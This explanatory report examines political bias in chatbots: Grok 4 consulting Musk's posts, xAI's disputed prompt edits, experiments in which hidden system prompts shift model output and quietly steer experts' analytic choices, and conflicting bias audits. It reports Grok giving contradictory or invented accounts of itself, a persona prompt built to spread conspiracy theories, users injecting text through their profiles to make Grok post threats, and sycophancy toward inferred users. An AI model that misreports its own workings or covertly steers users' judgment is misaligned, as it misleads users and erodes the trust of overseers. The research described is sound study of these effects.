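Within days of Grok 4's launch, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving an opinion. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 citations in the result concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 truth-seeking AI consults Musk's stance on sensitive topics*.

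Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported, and it answered "Israel". The displayed summary of its reasoning included a search of X for posts "from:elonmusk" containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and gave Musk's influence as a reason for the search.

Willison then looked for an instruction that would explain the search. Grok 4 readily repeated its system prompt, which told it to consult sources representing all sides of a controversial question and to assume that the media's viewpoints are biased. Neither the system prompt nor the instructions for the search tool mentioned Musk.

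Willison's best guess was that the behaviour came from the model's reasoning. The prompt begins by stating that the model is Grok 4 and that xAI built it, and the model had learned that Musk owns xAI. When someone asks for an opinion it doesn't have, looking up the owner's opinion is one way to answer. Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody at xAI had intended this.

Rewording the question supported Willison's explanation. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments despite the one-word limit. When another user asked the "you" version, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". This search and the one described earlier both look like attempts to find out which opinion Grok is supposed to give. But these are single runs, and Willison warned that the same prompt can give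 different results.

When the news agency AFP asked Grok 4 "Should we colonize Mars?", the chatbot went straight to Musk's recent posts and gave his opinion as the main answer, though it did not refer to him for most questions (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, 2025). The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* lists abortion, immigration and the First Amendment among the subjects that triggered such searches, while a question about the best type of mango did not.

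On 15 July, xAI gave nearly the same explanation as Willison. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

That fix doesn't prove the prompt was the cause, just as OpenAI's patch against flattery didn't. At least three things were needed: a sentence in the prompt identifying the model's developer, weights that associate that company with Musk, and a search tool that can find his posts. Removing any one of them might have stopped the behaviour. A proper test would delete the sentence about xAI, or give the same prompt and tools to another company's model, and count the searches for Musk's posts over many runs. Reading the prompt could rule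 out an explicit instruction to consult Musk, but it could not show which of the three factors mattered most.

xAI repaired a related fault on the same day. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet, where it found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and repeated the name. One week's scandal had become the next week's search result. The new instruction told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

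### Was the May edit really unauthorised?

Much of the doubt about xAI's explanations concerns whether the changes were really "unauthorized". Platformer noted that the company hadn't said who made the May edit, and that Musk often shared claims about discrimination against white South Africans, including several the day after the incident. The Trump administration had granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans that same week. The Decoder pointed out that this was the second time in three months that xAI had blamed an unapproved change, and that both suited Musk, its owner.

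xAI answered some of this. In February Babuschkin had denied that Musk was involved, and in a post he later deleted, which Willison preserves, he told a critic that people were reading too much into one employee's action. He added that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked of Grok. In May the company answered with its promises about review and monitoring, and still named nobody.

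The evidence pointing to the prompt doesn't show who approved the change. A lone employee working at three in the morning could have written a crude instruction that spoiled answers about baseball, but so could someone rushing to carry out an order from above. Musk's known views supply a motive in either case. Without an edit log or a named person, the only evidence that the change was "unauthorised" is xAI's own statement.

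Musk also announced some changes openly. WUSF (2025) recounts that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns. Musk's openness makes a secret order seem less necessary, but it also shows that moving Grok towards the owner's views was normal practice at xAI.

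The New York Times tested how much such changes affected Grok's answers. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, each time adding the system prompt that xAI had published on a given date, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). This method comes close to changing the prompt alone, but it can only test prompts that xAI published, which did not include the instructions blamed for the posts of 8 July.

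### Why Grok is a poor witness

During each incident, people asked Grok what had happened, and newspapers and users repeated its answers. In May it told several users that it had been instructed to treat "white genocide" as real. When CNBC asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok denied it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the edit. Platformer reported this but warned that chatbots make things up.

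In August 2025, X briefly suspended Grok's account. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) lists the explanations Grok then gave, including technical bugs, rules on hateful conduct and its own statements about genocide in Gaza. Grok also accused Musk and xAI of censoring it. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quotes a reply in which Grok claimed that the suspension had never happened and that a screenshot of it was fake. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok didn't actually know the reason. He had an interest in saying so, but Grok's accounts contradicted each other, so they can't all be true.

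A language model can repeat its system prompt because the prompt is part of its input. The input doesn't include who edited the prompt or why X suspended an account, but the model will answer questions about both even without the facts. When the AI expert David Caswell asked who might have changed Grok's prompt, Grok named Musk as "most likely". Anyone who had followed the news could have guessed the same, so the reply adds no evidence about who made the change.

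Even when a chatbot recites a system prompt, the text may not be its own prompt. A user asked Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, for its system prompt, and it refused. He then asked whether explicit instructions prevented it from answering, and Grok replied "Yes". Willison first reported this as a sign of secrecy, then added two less sinister possibilities. The website may have failed to display the prompt because it contained formatting tags. When Heavy produced some prompt text, it may have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

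Prompt text that Grok recites is more useful as evidence when several people get the same wording in new chats with search turned off, or when it matches a document from the company. xAI's Babuschkin confirmed the February instruction. xAI's later explanation indirectly supports Willison's reading of the Grok 4 prompt, although he would have missed any line that Grok failed to repeat.

A product's own code is a better source for its instructions than the chatbot's description of itself. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website revealed the instructions for several characters that users can talk to. The instructions for one character direct the model to convince people that a secret global cabal controls the world.

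### Published prompts and later incidents

xAI kept its promise to publish prompts for some months. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed files for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and the text that xAI inserts before requests to its API. Of the other companies it compared, only Anthropic published the prompts of its main chatbot.

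The updates then seem to have stopped. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page, which tracks the GitHub files, listed the last change as six months old and the project as inactive. In a post from about April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. The old files can still be useful for studying Grok as it was in 2025, but not for finding out what instructions it follows now.

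In August 2026, users got Grok on X to post abusive claims and threats about Musk by putting the words in their own profiles and asking it to repeat them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). The product had fed that text into the model's input, so a published system prompt would not have contained it. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which New Mexico has sued Musk and his companies, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children.

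The name Grok has also become a less reliable indication of which model produced a text. In October 2026, Musk announced that an app called Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and other companies' image and music generators, according to *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026). A biased answer from that app could therefore come from a model that Musk's company didn't train.

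## Two experiments on hidden system prompts

Outsiders could never run Grok with the instructions that xAI blamed for its worst posts, but researchers who write the hidden prompt themselves can change it and compare the answers. One team moved a sentence about the user from the hidden prompt to the user's message and compared the answers. Another team used a hidden prompt to give a coding agent an opinion, then looked for that opinion in the work of people who used the agent.

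### The same user, described in two places

Neumann and colleagues asked whether a fact about the user has a different effect when the operator supplies it than when the user does. Operators can have harmless reasons to supply such facts, such as making a model write more simply for a child.

The researchers listed 50 identities, based on the categories that EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive: race, political opinion, religion, union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation. One version of the test named the identity in a system prompt beginning "You are talking to", and another named it in a user message beginning "I am". Two other versions only hinted at the identity through the person's tastes, habits and values, and a control version left it out.

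Six commercial models from 2024 then wrote a 200-word description of each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 kinds of user. Each model wrote 2,500 descriptions for each way of stating the identity. A smaller language model, trained to recognise tone, scored how negative each description was.

For each described group j, the bias is the gap between the harshest and the mildest description that any audience received:

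B_j = max_i s_ij − min_i s_ij

Here s_ij is the negativity of the description of group j written for audience i. Suppose the most negative description of centrists, written for socialists, scores 0.70, and the least negative, written for liberals, scores 0.10. The bias for centrists is then 0.60. Neumann and colleagues averaged this bias over all 50 groups, once for the system prompt and once for the user's message, and subtracted the second average from the first. The bias score measures only differences between audiences, so a model that insulted centrists in the same words to everyone would score zero.

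| Provider | Smaller model | Difference | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | −0.003 | GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |

In five of the six models, the descriptions varied more between audiences when the identity was in the system prompt. For GPT-4o mini, the position made almost no difference. Hinting at the identity had a weaker effect than naming it. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the difference fell to 0.166.

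For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality and worker exploitation". When users said in their own message that they were socialists, the model wrote that centrists "typically occupy the middle ground of the political spectrum" and tend to be middle-class professionals. It gave a similarly neutral description to users who said they were nationalists, but when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, it wrote that centrists often lack courage and conviction.

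The same pattern appears across Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions. When the identity was in the system prompt, their tone depended heavily on who was reading, but when it was in the user's message, the tone depended mostly on which group the model was describing. Neumann and colleagues connect the dependence on the reader to sycophancy, although these users had expressed no opinion about centrists that the model could agree with.

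The bias measure uses only the two most extreme of 50 scores, so anything that makes the texts more variable will raise it, even if the variation favours nobody. But random variation probably doesn't explain most of the difference in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it would not make the tone change so consistently with the audience.

The larger model had the bigger difference in all three families. Neumann and colleagues suggest that models may become more prone to this bias as they get better at following system prompts. Three pairs of models are weak evidence for this trend. The provider also seems to matter at least as much as size, since the smaller Claude model had a bigger difference than the larger models from OpenAI and Google.

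### Changes in who gets priority

Neumann and colleagues also tested whether the position of the identity affects decisions. They wrote 40 scenarios about scarce resources, in areas such as healthcare, disaster response and legal rights. Each scenario had four cases that differed in one attribute, and the model had to rank them by priority. The user's identity was irrelevant to who deserved help.

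The researchers compared two rankings using Kendall's tau, which checks every pair of cases. If there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

In a scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Four cases make six pairs, and only B and C changed places, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The style changed more than the ranking. The model wrote formal English when the user's message gave the identity, but imitated Black American speech when the system prompt did, beginning "A'ight, so we talkin' 'bout organ transplants".

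The evidence that position affects rankings is weaker than the evidence that it affects descriptions. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, naming the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the control than naming it in the user's message, but the distances were similar. When the prompts only hinted at the identity, the larger models' rankings moved further with the hint in the user's message. The two positions also produced different rankings in all the models. However, almost any change of wording can reorder close cases, so this difference would be stronger evidence of an effect of position if it were larger than the difference between the rankings from two harmless rewordings.

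### Why position can matter

Moving a sentence from the system prompt to the user's message changes the model's input even if the wording stays the same. The software marks which text comes from the operator and which from the user, and the model processes these markers along with the words. "The user is a head nurse" can therefore produce a different next-token distribution in the system prompt than in the user's message.

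Models learn in fine-tuning to give the operator's text priority, so they may treat "I am a socialist" in a user's message as background but treat the same fact from the operator as an instruction about what kind of answer to write. This explanation fits the results, but Neumann and colleagues couldn't look inside commercial models, and they recommend further tests on models with public weights.

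Their experiment can't measure the effect of position alone because the wording also differed. After naming the identity, the system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". The version with the identity in the user's message had no such instruction, and its system prompt said only "You are a helpful assistant."

Asking a model to stay true to a socialist's identity is close to asking it for a socialist's view of centrists. Some models went further and wrote as if the identity were their own, with openings such as "As someone living with a chronic condition, I understand". The difference of 0.335 therefore combines the effects of the position and the extra instruction, and these results don't show how much each contributed. A cleaner test would put the same text in both positions.

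The combined effect is still useful for operators to know, because an operator that tells a model about its audience usually wants the model to adapt and may well add a similar instruction. An operator that only wanted simpler vocabulary for one group of readers could also get different opinions about other groups.

The six models are now two years old. The effect could be larger in current models if better instruction-following strengthens it, but later fine-tuning could also have reduced it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a newer study of two weeks of conversations by 38 people. That study concerns whether the model has information about the user, not where in the input the information appears. Having this information often made models agree with the user more. Short profiles from the product's memory had the largest effect in three of the five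 models, while one model showed no significant change.

### An agent with a hidden opinion

The descriptions of centrists were test outputs that nobody had to use. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin examined whether a lean in a hidden system prompt can pass into professionals' own work. Their trial, which Anthropic published on 27 October 2026, involved 50 analysts trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect a measure has had. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs code to carry out a task. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

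Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests the usual assumption that when experts work with AI agents, the agent does the calculations and the expert still makes the decisions that matter. The researchers invented a farming cooperative called Greenfields that offers its members a subsidised advice service. Its board would extend the service to all farms if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise end it. The analysts received data on the farms and had to estimate the service's effect and recommend what the board should do.

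The board had not defined productivity, and the data allowed several reasonable analyses. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options for the five decisions each analyst had to make.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in farms with and without the service | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences |
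| Farms covered | Those that had enrolled | All members |
| Weight of each farm | Equal | By production |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst on each decision. The hidden system prompt told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The researchers did not tell the analysts about any of this.

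On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have done so about 50% of the time, because the coin flips were unrelated to their preferences.

### Why the coin flip identifies the source

Some analysts had an agent that favoured yield per hectare, and others had one that favoured yield per unit of cost. Analysts were assigned to groups by coin flip, so the groups differed in training, experience and taste only by chance. Both groups used the same model, data and software. If the first group chose yield per hectare far more often, the difference must have come from the line in the system prompt.

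The researchers measured the effect as the difference between the two groups, averaged over the four decisions, and found it was 72 percentage points. This is consistent with the 86% figure, because if 86% of analysts choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the other, the difference is 72 points.

In ordinary use, there is usually no such comparison. Suppose nine out of ten analysts who work with Claude choose yield per hectare. They may be following Claude, but they may also have learned at university that it is the standard measure, and Claude may have learned the same from its training text. If Claude recommends the same option to everyone, nobody can see what the analysts would have chosen after the opposite advice.

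Claude Code seems to recommend much the same options to everyone. In a separate check without an assigned lean, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. At that rate, two analysts in separate sessions would both get that set of options about 83% of the time. If the agent made each of the five decisions by coin flip, their sets would match only about 3% of the time.

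When many teams use the same model, its views could look like agreement among many experts. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report published on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes the researchers' warning about this "false consensus". Ten analyses with the same result would normally strengthen confidence in it, but they add much less if the same agent made the main choices in all ten.

Transcripts of ordinary work can't establish who made a decision either. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an automatic classifier on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, to users. That figure measures who appeared to decide. If an agent argues for yield per hectare and the user replies "Yes, use that", the transcript doesn't show whether the user would have accepted the other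 measure just as readily. The sessions covered many kinds of work by people with very different levels of expertise, so the 70% doesn't contradict the 86%.

### How the lean reached the analysts' reports

In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position, and it rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option. In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first figure people hear pulls their later estimates towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974.

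Of the analysts who had already taken a position, 60% changed sides when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. This was also an effect the researchers had planned to measure.

When the analysts explained their choices in writing after the task, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's. The analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and none suspected that someone had set the agent's opinions in advance. Those who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

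The 15% doesn't mean the other analysts were hiding something. Someone justifying a statistical method will normally give a statistical reason, whoever suggested the method. An analyst who had always preferred yield per hectare would use some of the same standard arguments as the agent. The nearly identical wording is harder to explain this way. Together with the coin flips, it is good evidence that the hidden prompt influenced the explanations as well as the choices.

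People can misjudge such influences without any AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed prices influenced both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement.

### From four choices to a recommendation

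The agent's opinion about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. Analysts were 17 points more likely to choose the option the agent favoured (p = 0.069). The agent may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate, but that 23-point effect was not significant either.

The first four decisions gave the hidden prompt another way to affect the recommendation. Each could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, while the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%, according to another Chinese report (凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026)). Suppose one set of choices gives a benefit of 6% and another gives 1%. An analyst who applied the board's rule correctly would recommend extending the service in the first case and ending it in the second.

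Using only the agent's leans on those four decisions, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory and not part of the original plan. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, and with so few analysts per combination, a prediction rule can pick up chance patterns. The 82% therefore needs confirmation in a larger trial, although the threshold is a good reason to expect an effect of this kind.

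Someone who reads only the finished report would be unlikely to notice the lean. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data in politics, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. Independent AI reviewers approved the methods in 86% of the reports, and a majority of the human experts approved them in 78%. Each analysis could be defensible by itself, so the reviewers weren't necessarily careless. The bias was in the choice among defensible analyses, which a reader can see only by comparing several of them.

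### How far the trial's results apply

The trial was small, with 50 analysts, which is enough to establish the 72-point effect but not to settle whether the 17-point effect on the recommendation is real. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. Registering a plan before collecting any data prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the best result. The delay hardly weakens the evidence for the 72-point effect, but it is another reason for caution about the borderline results.

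The hidden prompt told the agent to take a side. An ordinary session might present both options more evenly, so the 86% can't be applied to everyday use of Claude Code. The cooperative and its data were also fictional. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. People who know a field well may have firmer opinions about how to measure productivity. But 凤凰网 reports that neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect within the trial.

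Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial can't show that the analysts relied on it too much. The agent may have improved their work. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But the comparison group had only 11 people, so the 55% represents about six analysts. Those 11 had also chosen to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

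Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or the analysts went along with it. Going along can be sensible if both options are acceptable and one is already on the screen. Persuasion is also plausible. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because they could quickly supply more information. Having the analysts repeat the task a week later without the agent could help distinguish the two explanations. Those it had persuaded should mostly make the same choices again, while those who had gone along might not.

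The researchers suggest that agents present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's opinion first. KIberblick advises people to write down their own preference before they prompt the agent. That would leave a record if their preference changed, but it might not prevent the change, since 60% of the analysts who already had an opinion gave it up when the agent disagreed.

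## Why audits of political bias disagree

Auditors choose the questions, the length of the answers and the definition of a left-wing argument. Two audits from 2026 reached very different conclusions about OpenAI's model. In June, the Washington Post reported that the model behind ChatGPT gave mostly left-leaning arguments. In October, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a far larger test in which OpenAI's model was mostly neutral and Grok was the exception.

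### What each audit found

For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*, the Post put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and one answer contained only right-leaning ones. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was 50% even for Arya, which the social network Gab markets as conservative. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Readers don't always want such balance, though, and Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory.

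*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reports the Chalmers audit. Before the Swedish election of 13 September, the researchers collected 97 policy proposals from online voting guides, which match users with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks based on real requests to chatbots, such as an essay, a press release or a tweet. Each combination had a neutral version, a version that called the proposal a good idea and a version that called it a bad idea. This gave 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or about 148,000 in all.

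Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text on a five-point scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it, or marked it as a refusal. With neutral prompts, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 issues. At least half of Grok's texts were balanced on only 9 issues, and at least half were entirely for the proposal on 50.

| Choice | Washington Post | Chalmers | Same? |
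|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Sweden, with prompts in Swedish | No |
| OpenAI model | GPT-5.5 | GPT Chat Latest, version of 5 May 2026 | Unclear |
| Anthropic model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No |
| Google model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
| Grok and DeepSeek | Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes |
| Access | API, no personalisation | API, no chat history | Yes |
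| Task | Answer a question | 77 kinds of writing | No |
| Format | Free text | Free text | Yes |
| Length | 30 words | Up to 1,024 tokens | No |
| System prompt | Not in The Decoder's account | None described | Unclear |
| Repeats | Not in The Decoder's account | One run per prompt at temperature 0 | Unclear |
| Scoring | Left, right or both | For or against the proposal | No |

This report takes its details about the Post's word limit and use of APIs from AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), a short summary of the Post's article. The Post published its code, so other researchers can check the remaining settings.

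### Which differences matter

The audits disagree most about GPT, and they may not have tested the same version. Their results are more consistent for the two models that both certainly tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro often took sides in both audits. Grok 4.3 took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights in the Post's test, and in the Swedish audit it opposed a third legal gender and supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act.

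But the scoring methods measure different things. In the Chalmers data, texts in favour of lower income tax and texts in favour of a wealth tax both count as support, although the first proposal is right-wing and the second is left-wing. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that their labels don't measure ideology. They converted the labels to a scale from +2 (entirely for) to −2 (entirely against) and averaged them over the writing tasks.

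| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Deport foreigners immediately, even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

Grok's answers on gender are consistently conservative. The other five models, on average, supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the law, a combination few Swedish voters would support. This is likely because a request to write about a proposal invites arguments for it. When the prompt was neutral, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues, but when the prompt called the proposal a bad idea, between 97% and 99% of each model's texts opposed it.

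An audit's result also depends on the writing task. Grok's average of −0.46 on a third legal gender comes from 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against, excluding 3 refusals. An auditor using only one of those 77 tasks could have reported that Grok's writing favours the change, opposes it or is balanced.

Answer length may also explain part of GPT's result. A 30-word limit leaves room for about two short arguments, so a model that usually gives the opposing view in its third paragraph will look one-sided. But the limit doesn't force a model to take sides, since Gemini nearly always included both views.

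The reference point for measuring bias depends on the country chosen. Bruinsma and colleagues compared six models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six came closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but the differences in distance between parties were too small to rule out chance. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes this as a position near the middle of Swedish politics.

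That conclusion depends partly on the scale. The voting guides give each party −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every issue, with no zero. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 throughout, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers. The party that most often chose "agree" over "completely agree" would come out closest, whatever its politics. All 48 distances in the study lie between 1.45 and 1.92, so no model is very close to any party.

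The scoring models can also make mistakes. Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared 540 texts for two people to label independently, but that check is unfinished. The risk may be greater when models label text as left or right. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models asked to classify news articles frequently labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. An audit that used such a model as its judge could find a left-wing bias in balanced answers.

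### Existing policies and new ones

In another study from autumn 2026, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (Environmental Research Communications), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović asked chatbots for advice on policies with a trade-off, changing only whether the policy was already in force. In one example, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot recommends against the pause, but if the pause is already in force and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

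ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 24 scenarios, covering four topics, three kinds of user and two phrasings. The researchers ran each scenario with every trade-off from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which produced 28,800 answers. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new.

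The study also reports that the odds of a go-ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two averages alone give a ratio of about 4.5, so the higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same scenario. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation. Advice on recipes and home heating, however, showed no clear bias.

An effect of this size could easily look like political bias. Suppose a model's answers don't depend on whether a policy is left-wing or right-wing, but they support 70% of existing policies and 34% of new ones. If an auditor asks whether a country without a wealth tax should introduce one, the model's answer is usually no, which looks right-wing. If the auditor asks whether a country with the tax should keep it, the same model's answer is usually yes, which looks left-wing.

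*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports a similar result from Switzerland. Barmettler gave 66 models a 75-question voting guide and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with members on the left and steadily less with those further right. He then asked nine leading models how they would vote in 48 real referendums, and the left-wing pattern mostly disappeared. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Both tests required a definite answer, so forced choice alone can't explain why their results differed. The models seem to resist concrete changes when asked to vote on them, but argue for them when asked to write about them, as in the Swedish tasks.

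Preferring an existing policy can be reasonable. A law in force has probably survived some debate, and repealing it costs time and money. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) removed both reasons by telling models that the "current" label was random and that switching was free. Under those conditions, several of the effects were small. The tasks and models differed from those in the climate study, so this result doesn't refute the 70% and 34% figures, but some of that gap may reflect sensible assumptions about what "existing" implies.

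### The dispute over forced choice

Until recently, most audits used questionnaires. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four answers, ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. The test then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

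Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, 10 of which forced the model to pick an answer. When the researchers removed that instruction and tested ten models, three of the four GPT models gave no usable answers, and even the most compliant model failed to choose on about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals.

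Results also depended on how the prompt pressed the model to choose an answer. Some prompts included a warning that the user would lose their job, or that their grandmother would die, unless the model chose. One GPT-3.5 version complied more often with these warnings, the Llama 2 models stopped answering, and GPT-4 hardly ever chose under any of the prompts.

Even harmless rewording changed the results. Mistral's economic score went from −3.6 to −6.0, on a scale from −10 to 10, when it was asked how it "perceives" a statement instead of what its "perspective" is. Across ten such wordings, Mistral contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. Each model's two most distant results were further apart than the positions the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

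A questionnaire may create much of the bias it is meant to measure. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that a forced choice can't distinguish a model that favours progressive policies from one that would normally list arguments on both sides but has to pick an answer. Models may also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which is why *Framing the Narrative* (2026) added free-text answers to its multiple-choice test. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a score may also partly reflect who the model assumes is asking.

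Even when audits use free text, their results depend on the type of request. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), every model could argue either side of a policy question almost equally well when asked to. When users asked for advice on a real decision, the models followed the users' stated preferences less, and their own opinions influenced the answer. An audit based on persuasive essays could therefore find little bias in a model that steers people who ask it what to do. A model can also decline to give an opinion in its first reply and reveal one later, so *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tests models in longer conversations.

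### A lean that survives rewording

The first evidence for a stable lean comes from the same 2024 experiment. Rewording moved Mistral and GPT-3.5 a long way on the map, changing the size of their lean, but both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings.

Later work confirmed this under far more varied test conditions. Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight small and medium-sized open models, each in 300 set-ups covering 14 languages. Most models still leaned left-libertarian on average, but instructions, language and answer format all changed the scores considerably.

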